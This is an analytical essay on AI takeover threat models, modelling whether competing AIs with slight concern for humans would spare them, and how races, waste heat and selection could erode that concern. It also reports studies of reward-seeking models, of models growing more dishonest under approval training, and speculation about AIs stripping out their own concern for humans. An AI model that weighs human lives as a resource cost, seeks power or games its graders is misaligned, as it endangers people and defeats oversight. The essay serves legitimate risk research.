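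The same reader's example of an AI that might spare people shows how demanding the decision rule is. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. He thought that the 8 billion points it would lose by killing everyone would be enough to make it slow its expansion. But by Ord's figures, a month's delay loses at least 17 billion stars, worth 17 trillion points, so the AI would accept a delay of only about 20 minutes to spare everyone.

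MacAskill is more optimistic than Greenblatt. He gives the human species a better than even chance, and perhaps 80 percent or more, of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowered humanity. But he includes cases where people give up power more or less willingly, which Greenblatt's definition of a takeover largely leaves out. The species could also survive even if billions of people died.

In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Linch found it more plausible that an AI takeover would kill under 5 percent or over 95 percent of people than something like 35 percent. John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, made a longer case for this in 2026. He thinks people would fight back as the oceans began to boil, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then the toll can rise suddenly. He compares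 this to plane crashes. About half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board, and few kill between a third and a half of those aboard. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it stood to gain or lose, since when today's models defy people, they are usually confused or have slipped into a malicious persona.

Greenblatt's average of 50 percent does not mean that he expects half of humanity to die. An even chance of almost no deaths or almost total extinction would have the same average. Levin's more important disagreement is about the average itself, which he puts at 89 percent after a takeover. Overall, he gives superintelligence a 29 percent chance of killing nearly everyone or leaving only a tiny captive remnant, an 8 percent chance of killing between 1 and 99 percent, and a 63 percent chance of killing fewer. The 89 percent follows if every takeover falls into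 the two deadlier groups and the middle one averages half:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

On that reading, his figures rule out a takeover that almost everyone survives, but the argument from slight concern predicts that outcome if the AI is secure and patient.

An AI with very little concern could also produce the kind of partial survival that Levin thinks unlikely. If sheltering everyone took six weeks of its output, an AI willing to give up only two days of output could shelter about 5 percent of people, or 400 million. Levin's point about resistance would still apply, because the other 7.6 billion would have every reason to fight. The AI could save the 400 million safely only if it was already so strong that the rest could not stop it.

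## How competition raises the cost of sparing humans

An AI with no rivals could wait a month for people and lose only a very small share of the galaxies it could reach. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano explained why this might not hold for AIs fighting one another, which he considered the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. The AIs gain almost nothing as a group if they all go a couple of days faster, but one that does so alone can end up with a much larger share of everything. An AI might therefore have to develop as fast as possible, or take resources from people, to win a war.

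Competition could lead AIs to stop sparing humans even if the AIs' values stayed the same. An AI might still be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people, but sparing them would now take more than that.

### A race between two AIs

Suppose that two AIs have equally large industries, and that each industry doubles in a time *T*. One AI pauses for a time *δ* so that people can survive, while the other keeps going. The second AI is then *δ*/*T* doublings ahead, so its industry is 2^(*δ*/*T*) times as large. The first AI's share of the total is

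1 / (1 + 2^(*δ*/*T*)).

If it had kept going, it would have had half. The table gives the results for a pause of one month.

| Time for industry to double | Share of the AI that paused | Loss compared with not pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 33% |
| 2 weeks | 18% | 64% |
| 1 week | 5% | 91% |

An AI without rivals would lose about one part in 60 billion of its resources by waiting a month. With a single equal rival, it would lose about 1.7 billion times as much by waiting that long, even if industry takes a year to double. Against such a rival, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people could pause for only about a tenth of a second. An AI willing to give up a thousandth, which Greenblatt counts as a much stronger motive, could pause for about a day.

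Recent estimates suggest that an automated economy would start near the second row of the table. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

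*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates that robots would at first double in number about once a year. After one to five doublings, improved technology would make them multiply twice as fast. The note bases its upper limit on the speed on biology, where rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. A race could therefore begin in the second row of the table and end in the last.

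If growth speeds up in this way, a pause can set an AI back much more than it first seemed. Suppose that each AI speeds up only through its own experience. An AI that pauses for a month then follows the same path as its rival, a month behind. If industry doubled once a year at the time of the pause but once a week by the end of the race, the AI that paused would finish more than four doublings behind and lose 91 percent of its holdings. If discoveries instead spread quickly to both AIs, it would lose only the twelfth of a doubling that it missed, or about 3 percent of its holdings.

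In the Forethought article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), Davidson uses similar reasoning to explore how one country could come to control more than 99 percent of world output. One argument is that an economic lead keeps widening when growth accelerates.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the AIs' shares stop changing when the race ends. This could happen if they made peace and divided the reachable galaxies in proportion to their strength. One commenter on Soares's post expected something like this, with a conflict among AIs ending in a negotiated settlement. Under such a settlement, an AI that fell behind during a few years of competition would have a smaller share forever.

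A different ending would change this result. An AI that paused would lose almost nothing if the settlement gave each AI an equal share regardless of strength, but it might lose everything, even after a short pause, if the stronger AI could destroy the weaker one. It could also catch up if its rival ran out of room to grow.

The number of rivals matters less. If one of many equal AIs pauses for a month, it loses almost 6 percent of its holdings when holdings double yearly and half when they double monthly. Facing many rivals instead of one at most doubles the loss.

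The model also treats sparing people as a single pause, but a permanent burden could be worse because its effects compound. Industry would have to double about 44 times to go from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun. An AI that grew 1 percent more slowly than an equal rival throughout would end up with about 15 percent less than if it had kept pace.

Anything an AI gives up at the start matters for the same reason. Suppose it leaves people land and machines worth 1 percent of its starting industry. If its industry doubled every year, an AI without rivals would make this up in about five days and lose about three trillionths of the galaxies. An AI with an equal rival would lose half a percent of its final holdings.

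According to Binder, an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. After five years, a rival of the same initial size that doubled every year would be four times as large. He therefore expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of what they produce to stay competitive. The same pressure would apply to an AI that wanted to spend some of its output on people.

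### One AI's restraint may save nobody

When AIs compete, one AI may not save people by pausing, because another that doesn't pause can still make Earth unlivable. The model so far doesn't include this possibility.

Waste heat is the clearest example. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that computers produce it at a rate proportional to the scale and speed of their computing. More efficient chips would produce less heat per calculation, but an AI in a race would probably use the saving to compute more. The heat spreads through the whole atmosphere, so an AI cannot protect the people in its territory by keeping its own factories small.

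If one of two equal AIs stops building on Earth, the other's industry will produce as much heat as both would have, only one doubling time later. If one of ten equal AIs stops, the other nine will make up for it in about a seventh of a doubling time, or eight weeks if industry doubles every year.

The table shows the result for two AIs, A and B, whose industries double every month. Each can either race or wait a month while it makes its growth safe for people.

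| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | People live. A and B get half each. | People die. A gets a third and B gets two thirds. |
| **A races** | People die. A gets two thirds and B gets a third. | People die. A and B get half each. |

If B waits, A could save everyone by waiting too, but it could also raise its share from a half to two thirds by racing. It would wait only if its concern for people was worth more to it than a third of its holdings. If B races, people will die whatever A does, so by waiting A would give up a third of its holdings without saving anyone.

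An AI with slight concern therefore races in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both race and everyone dies. Yet each AI would have preferred that both wait, because it would then have lost only one part in 60 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the AIs could escape with an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

Stronger concern would help only up to a point. With yearly doublings, A would gain about 3 percent by racing while B waited, so if A were willing to give up 5 percent of its holdings for people, it would wait as long as it expected B to wait too. If it expected B to race, it would still have no reason to wait.

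B might also not care about people at all. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers AIs that don't want fast industrial expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. He points out that if several AIs have some power and only some want to expand fast, the expansion will happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it. A war to protect people would probably put far more than a billionth of an AI's resources at risk.

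Binder describes the same problem among governments. If one US state restricted robots, the factories would move to another state. If the United States gave up the technology while China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could stop every other country from building the robots.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar trap among companies that replace workers with AI and so weaken the consumer demand they all depend on. In the model, companies automate far more than is good for them as a group, even if they foresee this, and both workers and owners lose. More competition and better AI make the problem worse. Of the remedies in the paper, only a tax on automation works.

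The comparison with AIs is loose, but the differences make the AI case look worse. The owners in the model lose money when demand falls, whereas an AI with slight concern for humans hardly minds if people die. Competing AIs also have no government that can tax them, as companies do.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same obstacle when AIs help people instead of harming them. In their model, a family of AIs that spends resources on people grows more slowly, but a thriving human population can benefit every family, including those that didn't help. The helpers gain an advantage only if people reward them in particular, for example by repairing them first after a breakdown. This incentive can disappear once AIs can repair themselves. After a takeover, people would probably have little to offer an AI that had helped them.

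### Would AIs compete for people?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that competition among AIs could protect people. He imagines several superintelligences that care nothing for humans, each strong enough to take whatever it wants from the people in its own territory. These people produce something the AI needs, such as zinc. If the AI takes too much, they can move some of their production to a rival that takes less.

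For example, suppose that an AI could take 100 units of zinc this year, after which enough people would leave that it got only 20 a year. If it showed some restraint, it could take 60 every year. It loses 40 units this year by holding back but gains 40 in every later year. In Thompson's model, the AI holds back if

*d* ≥ (100 − 60) / (100 − 20) = 0.5,

where *d* is the value it places on a unit next year compared with a unit now. A patient AI would therefore leave people enough to make them stay, even though it had no concern for them.

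This works only if people produce something that the AI can't get with fewer resources in another way. Thompson relies on comparative advantage because he thinks a superintelligence would have better uses for its own computing power than mining zinc. But an AI could build simpler machines for mining, and the comparison between a worker's food and an AI chip suggested that people may not be worth the energy it takes to feed them.

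People also can't escape heat by moving to another AI's territory. Thompson extends his reasoning to pollution in two other cases, one where a government can punish the AI and one where a single AI rules everyone. A patient sole ruler would limit its pollution, because people harmed by it would produce less for the AI to take. With several AIs, each would bear only part of that loss but keep all the extra output from its own factories. So even if people were useful to AIs, Thompson's argument about pollution would apply better to one dominant AI than to many competing ones.

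### What a racing AI could afford

Greenblatt says his argument does not apply to a race of this kind if the AIs cannot coordinate and each would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by trying to keep people alive. He seems to think this fairly unlikely, since it is only one of the reasons for his 20 percent chance that a small motive to spare humans would fail.

He had discussed the problem earlier in an online exchange about whether AIs would be slightly kind. If AIs boiled the oceans in an all-out race, one that wanted to save people might have to build huge shelters. An AI that cared about people only a millionth or a billionth as much as about everything else might not devote enough resources to build them. But Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before the damage became that severe.

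Shelters would at least let one AI save humans without its rivals' help, which it could not do just by restraining itself. If sheltering everyone took six weeks of the world's output, as estimated earlier, an AI with half the world's industry would need 12 weeks of its own output. If industry doubled every year, building the shelters would reduce the AI's holdings by about 8 percent.

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could shelter about 100 people. With a millionth it could shelter about 100,000, and with a trillionth it could not shelter anyone. It could save more people by building the shelters later, when each would take a smaller share of its larger industry. But it would have to finish before the heat killed the people it wanted to save.

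The same difficulty applies to brain scans, because the AI would have to make them early even if it ran them only after the race. If scanning everyone took two days of its output, a racing AI whose holdings doubled every year would lose about 0.2 percent of them, compared with about a trillionth for an AI without rivals. If the racing AI gave up only a billionth of its holdings, it could scan about 4,000 people.

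In such a race, AIs with slight concern for humans might therefore still prevent extinction but let almost everyone die. A hundred people in a shelter would count as survivors in Greenblatt's estimates if their descendants lasted for 300 years. Several such AIs could each save a hundred people. They would also have to leave one another's shelters alone, which might be difficult in a war, but an AI would gain very little by destroying a shelter that small.

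Competition could also price people out of food and land before the climate became unlivable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI could bring back the conditions Thomas Malthus described, in which a growing population competes for a limited supply of necessities. AIs that multiplied quickly could make basic goods unaffordable for people, who might also be too weak to defend their property.

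Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 percent of the energy in the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies. Solar panels that were 20 percent efficient would have to cover a quarter of the planet to supply that much power. They would add much less heat than fusion, but if they were all on land, they would take up most of it and leave little room for farms.

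### How long would AIs compete on Earth?

AIs might settle their conflicts before their factories threatened anyone. Warming the planet by 7 degrees would take between nine and ten doublings of humanity's energy use. If energy use doubled every year, that would take more than nine years, during which an AI could grow as fast as its rivals without overheating Earth. If it doubled every two weeks, the same growth would take about four months.

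Whether the conflict lasts long enough to be dangerous therefore depends much more on how many times industry doubles than on how many years pass. People would have little time left once the heat became noticeable. One more doubling would bring the warming to about 13 degrees, and another to about 25, leaving aside feedbacks such as melting ice.

A short war could also kill people more directly, because AIs might seize what people need long before the planet overheated. If an AI was willing to give up only a billionth of its chance of winning to spare people, it would not keep a power station running for a hospital when it needed that station for its defences.

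AIs might also do most of their growing in space. Energy use would have to double 44 times to go from humanity's current level to the Sun's full output, and almost 35 of those doublings would come after industry on Earth had caused 7 degrees of warming. An AI could keep its factories on Earth small enough to be safe for humans and use what they made to build more in space. If industry grew just as fast there, the AI would lose almost nothing to a rival by limiting its growth on Earth.

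But the AI would lose a lot if it reached Earth's safe limit before it could build quickly in space. *The industrial explosion* suggests that energy use on Earth could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The upper figure is about as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, and nobody could live outdoors with that much extra heat. If the safe limit were 700 times today's use, an AI that ignored people could double energy use almost four more times before reaching the upper figure. If one AI stopped at the safe limit and an equal rival doubled four more times, the rival would become 16 times as large, and the first AI would have about 6 percent of the total.

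It would therefore matter a great deal to people whether AIs could build good factories in space before they overheated Earth. If space was the better place to build by then, even AIs with no concern for humans would put most of their new factories there, although they might still use Earth for materials later. If Earth remained better for a few more doublings, an AI that moved its factories early would fall behind, and its rivals would heat the planet anyway.

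### An early winner

Soares expected less of this kind of conflict than Christiano did, apparently because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. If one AI could quickly defeat the others, there would be no long race, and the winner would lose almost nothing by waiting a month to spare humans.

A large economic lead would not by itself be enough for slight concern to spare humans. Binder notes that if industry doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. An AI with that lead over a single rival would have 80 percent of the total, but would still lose about 1.2 percent of its holdings by pausing for a month. With 99 percent, it would lose about 0.06 percent, which is 600,000 times as much as an AI with slight concern might be willing to give up.

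For the loss to fall below a billionth, the rival would have to hold less than one part in 60 million of the total, which would put the leader almost 26 doublings ahead. The lead must be this large because even a small rival keeps growing during the pause and takes a slightly larger share of everything the two will eventually own.

But an AI with 99 percent of the world's industry could probably stop its rival from growing at all, by taking the rival's factories or preventing it from sending anything into space. It would then be a dominant AI and could wait without falling behind. An AI can pause safely if it has the power to stop rivals, which it might gain through better weapons or by breaking into their computers while its industry is still quite small.

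It is uncertain how soon one AI could do this. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post put the chance that several groups would be competing at 80 percent at most, and could easily imagine just one AI in charge. He expected AI to go from doing all of AI research to being far beyond human level in less than six months, so a group half a year ahead might face only much weaker rivals. But if the leading groups were a few weeks apart, or if each could protect its factories and weapons from the others, perhaps none could win before their industries had grown large enough to ruin Earth.

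## Whether competition would remove the concern itself

An AI competing with others might let people die because sparing them would set it back too far, even though it still preferred them to live. If AIs competed for long enough, perhaps hardly any would have that preference, because concern for humans doesn't help an AI gain resources.

### Many generations of successors

Eli Tyre argued, in the online discussion of whether AIs would be slightly kind, that competition would select which values AIs end up with. He expects a huge number of AIs, many of which will build further AIs. Some will care about humans more than others, and some will be more careful about what they build. The AIs that are best at seizing resources, and that build successors with the same ability, will multiply. In his view, after many generations AIs will have whatever values worked best early on, and those values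 will shape the universe from then on.

Tyre thinks this process is especially likely to wear away tiny amounts of concern. For slight concern to save humanity, some early AIs would need to have it, and AIs would need to learn to cooperate well enough to stop the selection before many generations passed. He would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to do this, so the question for him is whether they would learn in time.

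Similar arguments long predate this debate. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined a future where people run as software and can copy themselves almost instantly. Some hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. Others prefer to do it themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, but they work less efficiently, so the first group outcompetes them. Without predicting this outcome, Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to rule it out, because the things people value, such as humour and friendship, may not always help anyone to multiply.

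An AI that spends part of its income on humans is in much the same position as one of these hobbyists. Bostrom thinks they could lose either by running out of resources and dying out, or by keeping everything they have while faster-growing competitors take nearly all the rest. He considers both disastrous, because so much of the universe would go to waste. But people who only want to survive would be much better off in the second case, because they could live under the protection of an AI that held a single star, even if its competitors held every other star. Bostrom doubts, however, that such a minority could protect its property from stronger competitors in the long run.

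He also points out that the change could come early, because groups that expect their hobbies to make them fall behind may give up those hobbies before anyone overtakes them.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where selection would lead among colonists spreading between the stars. Each settlement grows for a while and then launches probes, and whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Let *x* be the distance that a probe travels, *T* the time between founding one settlement and founding the next, and *N* the average number of new settlements that each one founds. The colonists at the front will be those whose strategy gives the highest

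*x* / *T*, subject to *N* ≥ 1.

If *N* were above 1, some colonists could use the surplus to travel faster, and their descendants would pull ahead. Settlements at the front therefore launch many probes, and on average only one of them founds a new settlement. A lineage that set resources aside for anything other than expansion would fall behind.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or change, that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, and that the process has gone on for a long time. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that his settlements are close together, which gives selection many generations to work. If probes flew straight to distant galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, there would be only a few generations. But that plan does not aim for the highest possible speed, so competing AIs might not follow it.

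People also live where the expansion starts, far from Hanson's frontier, so AIs in a distant galaxy could lose all concern for humans without harming anyone on Earth. His finding about when colonists leave is more worrying. In two versions of his model, colonists with the values that selection favours would wait until growth at home had slowed before setting out. AIs like that would keep building around the Sun as long as industry there was growing fast.

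### A gentle start

In his 2025 scenario, Arnold assumes much better conditions than he actually expects. The early AIs are fairly kind and leave Earth alone, defensive systems catch any AI that tries to seize power, and the AIs have something like property rights. But nobody has fully solved the problem of giving AIs the right values, and no single authority controls them all.

Arnold uses his experience of playing Factorio to show how even well-meaning agents might come to push weaker ones aside. In this video game, a stranded traveller has to build an industry to get home. Arnold tried not to harm the planet's native creatures, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found oil elsewhere, after a long delay. Then the creatures kept attacking a mine he had built near them, and he noticed how much easier everything would be if they were gone.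 A game is weak evidence, so he also gives examples from history. The United States gave some land back to Native Americans once it controlled the whole continent, but the land was not particularly good.

At first, the AIs in Arnold's scenario could grow without taking anything from one another, because the solar system would have plenty of unclaimed matter. He calls such a period a "dream time", Hanson's name for our own era, in which wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries and people can afford to look after strangers. The AIs' dream time would end once they had claimed everything except Earth. They would also think and reproduce so fast that hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change could happen in one year, so Arnold expects most biological humans to be gone within decades. Some might end up as software, perhaps without really agreeing to it. Others might escape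 into deep space, where AIs would later consume their habitats.

One commenter thought the AIs might turn out to have good values, even if nobody could be confident of it beforehand. Arnold replied that he was arguing against the hope that people could muddle through with AIs that were only partly on their side, not against the commenter's view.

### How fast would slight concern disappear?

Christiano thinks that selection against tiny amounts of kindness is close to zero, so whether AIs have any will depend mostly on how their minds happen to form. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that one lineage of AIs spends a share *s* of its output on humans and reinvests the rest, while an equal rival reinvests everything. If the rival grows at a rate *g*, the first lineage grows at (1 − *s*)*g*. After a time *t*, its size relative to the rival is

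e^((1 − *s*)*gt*) / e^(*gt*) = e^(−*sG*), where *G* = *gt*.

*G* is the number of times that the rival has grown by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output takes

ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 31

such steps. By Ord's figures, all the stars within reach give off about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun, which adds another 46 and brings *G* to 77.

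| Share of output spent on humans | Shortfall once AIs use all the Sun's power | Shortfall once they use every reachable star |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 0.000003% | 0.000008% |
| A millionth | 0.003% | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% |
| 1% | 27% | 54% |
| 10% | 95% | 99.95% |

A lineage that devoted 1 percent of its output to humans would end up less than half as large as its rival. One that devoted a billionth would fall behind by about 8 parts in 100 million, so if it started with half of all resources, it would finish with 49.999998 percent. The last column probably overstates the effect of selection, because AIs could expand beyond the solar system only as fast as their probes could travel.

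People also don't need more just because AIs grow. If a lineage gave people a fixed amount equal to 1 percent of its initial output, that amount would soon be a negligible share of its output. The lineage would finish only about 1 percent behind its rival instead of 54 percent.

All this assumes that an AI can spare humans by giving up a small share of its output. If sparing them instead meant pausing for a month during a race, an AI that paused would fall far behind. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its output would not pause, so it would keep up with its rivals and keep its concern. Selection mainly removes concern strong enough to make an AI accept a serious loss, so slight concern could survive a fierce race without saving anyone.

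One participant in the discussion suggested that AIs might keep more kindness if they failed to cooperate, because some would still have minor values that nobody had removed yet.

The same calculation gives less support to Arnold's claim that a single lineage bent on expansion would be enough. Suppose such a lineage starts with a millionth of all industry and grows 20 percent faster than the rest. By the time AIs use all the Sun's power, it would have only about 0.05 percent of the total. To take over within decades, it would need a larger advantage or a way to seize what others have.

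A small minority of AIs with no concern for humans could kill people without taking over. If it controlled 0.05 percent of the Sun's output, it would have about a million times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Even if nearly all AIs still had slight concern for humans, they would have to stop that minority to keep people alive. They could do so easily if they acted together, but each might leave the job to the others.

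### Being generous later

Greenblatt objected to Tyre's argument for a different reason. An AI that mostly wants long-run power can do whatever competition demands, so it will keep up with AIs that want nothing else. If it also cares slightly about humans, competition would not select against that concern. Greenblatt accepts that if competition lasted for ever, all surviving AIs would have to behave much as if they wanted only power. But they could have other motives for behaving that way, and AIs should be able to keep their values stable much more easily than humans have.

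Shulman had made a similar case about colonising space. He imagined two civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one, the Locusts, that only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can copy the Locusts until it reaches the farthest galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this, which he thought might slow them by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the other probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. In an endless universe the lag would eventually grow too large, but the universe's expansion leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach.

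A commenter replied that this strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find a human who has it.

Both arguments assume that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and will therefore do no worse, which Christiano has called strategy-stealing. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) said he thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, and an agent that wanted to use the galaxy would be reluctant to do the same. An agreement would not help either, because Locusts like burning things up. One commenter on the talk was less worried and guessed that leaving Locusts completely unchecked would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's expected value.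 He thought much more would be at stake if attackers in space had the advantage over defenders.

Carlsmith mentions that strategy-stealing could also fail because agents with good values may need to protect frail biological humans, while their rivals have nothing so vulnerable to defend. This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's reply. Shulman's civilisation loses nothing by waiting, because the happy lives it wants to create don't exist yet, but the 8 billion people alive now need air, food and a tolerable climate all the time. An AI that copied its ruthless rivals until the competition was over could still care about humans but have none left to spare. At best, it might scan people's brains early on and run the scans later.

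Tyre accepted that patient AIs could keep their other aims, but he doubted that the first AIs would be patient. He thinks an AI can compete well either because its values happen to suit the competition or because it plans far enough ahead to do what works, and that an AI with neither advantage will lose out. He expects early AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent in roughly the way humans are, so selection would act more on their values at first and more on their planning ability later. He expects AIs to lose less of their concern for humans the sooner they become good long-term planners.

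Short-sightedness matters less than Tyre suggests when an AI's concern for humans is very slight. A short-sighted AI that spends a billionth of its output on humans still falls behind by only 8 parts in 100 million. His argument is much stronger for AIs that act on impulse and sometimes give up far more than they would on reflection. Those AIs might fall behind by being kind, and their successors might be less kind as a result.

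### Fixed resources, new designs and deliberate removal

AIs might also compete long after they had stopped growing. In a contest over a fixed amount of resources, selection can act in every round, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. If AIs with slight concern did a billionth worse in every round, it would take about 690 million rounds to halve their numbers relative to the rest. That would take 79,000 years at one round an hour, or 22 years at one a second.

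How the AIs divided the burden would make a big difference. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, but an AI that owned a thousandth of the Sun's output and supplied all of Earth's light alone would give up nearly half a millionth of what it had. At one round an hour, the numbers of such AIs relative to the rest would halve in about 176 years. Bostrom describes the same difficulty with a million agents who might all want there to be hobbyists in the far future. Each spends its money on something else because it knows its own contribution will hardly matter.

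Redesign could remove concern for humans much faster than selection could. Suppose AIs build a better version of themselves every week, and each redesign has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving out that concern and almost no chance of restoring it. After 69 redesigns, or about 16 months, half of the lineages would have lost it, even if concern never put any of them at a disadvantage.

Shulman points out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so digital minds should change by accident far less often than living things. Bostrom agrees about plain copying errors, but he notes that minds can also change as they learn, gain new abilities or combine parts of other minds, and he doubts that anyone could predict all the results. AIs could prevent such changes by banning all experimentation, which would let rivals easily overtake them. An AI that valued its concern for humans would try to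 build it into its successors. If the concern was slight, however, the AI might not check very carefully that they shared it.

Several people in the discussion expected AIs to remove the concern on purpose. One wrote that AIs would modify themselves to stop wasting resources. Another granted that it might take many mutations to lose a handicap of one part in a million, but thought an AI could remove the handicap at once if it decided that winning was all that mattered.

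An AI would gain very little by removing its own concern for humans. It would save the billionth of its resources that it would have spent on them, but by its own values that was worth spending. Its rivals might try to exploit its concern by threatening to kill people, but they could not extract more than a billionth that way either. An AI would be more likely to remove its concern for humans if it came with other traits the AI wanted to remove, such as a reluctance to lie or break rules.

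### Traits that spread by accident

Competition could make concern for humans disappear even if that concern takes up almost none of an AI's resources. If AIs that care about people also tend to be more honest, and honesty puts them at a disadvantage, they will become rarer. Genes can spread through a similar link between traits. Biologists call a gene a hitchhiker if it spreads because it sits near a useful one on the same stretch of DNA.

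An equation that George Price published in 1970 describes this. Let *z* be 1 for an AI that has slight concern and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves. If copies inherit the trait unchanged, then from one generation to the next

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

The covariance measures how closely concern for humans and number of copies go together, whatever the reason. Suppose half of all AIs have slight concern, and these AIs leave 1 percent fewer copies than the rest because they are more honest. Their share falls from 50 to 49.75 percent in one generation and to about 27 percent after 100. The calculation does not depend on how much an AI spends on humans.

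*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that the later stages of language model training select for or against, even though nobody set out to reward them. It tracks these traits both in what a model writes and in its internal activity. This is probably the closest existing research to Tyre's argument, because slight concern for humans would be a trait of this kind. Developers would not directly reward or punish it, so whether training strengthened or weakened it would depend on the traits that went with it.

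The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. If developers reward a model for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a game level, the model may learn to run to the right, which works only in that game. A model that instead works out what its grader rewards can do well in every game. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first.

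There is some experimental evidence that training on rewards has this effect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. If such a model were kind only to please its grader, it might not stay kind after a takeover.

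A reward-seeking model could still have slight concern for humans. It would score as well as a model without that concern, because the two would give the same answers in almost every test. Training would therefore do little to remove the concern or to preserve it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do as well as possible in training, but adds that good motives in general can come close. It may help to tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that it does not learn to think of itself as a cheat.

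### Models that compete for customers and votes

Before any takeover, companies and their customers will decide which AIs spread. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competing for human approval changes a model. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

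The model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. They used GPT-4o to check the messages from before and after training for harmful content. The table gives some of the results, with the gain being the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points.

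| Model and task | Method | Gain | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | Second | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | Second | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | Second | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | Second | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | First | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% |

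Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth. Real people, like the simulated audience, tended to prefer sales pitches from the trained version of Llama, choosing them over the original version's in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent).

But success and dishonesty did not always increase together. After the first kind of training, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often but won almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. So dishonesty may sometimes have spread for reasons other than helping the models win, as a hitchhiking trait does.

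The experiment is weak evidence about concern for human survival. A model that exaggerates what headphones can do might still prefer that humanity survive, and El and Zou did not test for that. They also trained single models briefly, whereas Tyre and Arnold have in mind many lineages competing over many generations. Finally, the models were competing to please people, which can reward flattery and lies but also gives a model a reason to serve the people it depends on.

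Developers can also deliberately select for good behaviour. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and used them to reward models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They wanted to test whether this behaviour would last and carry over to situations outside the training. As long as companies choose which models to copy, they can keep favouring kind ones, though a company that is losing customers may be tempted to favour whatever sells. After a takeover, the AIs would choose which successors to build.

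## Whether competing AIs could agree to spare Earth

Competing AIs could spare people without falling behind if they all agreed to wait and could rely on one another to keep the agreement. When industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses alone for a month loses a third of its holdings to an equal rival, but if both pause, each loses far less than a billionth. The two AIs would then act as one dominant AI, and slight concern could again be enough to spare people.

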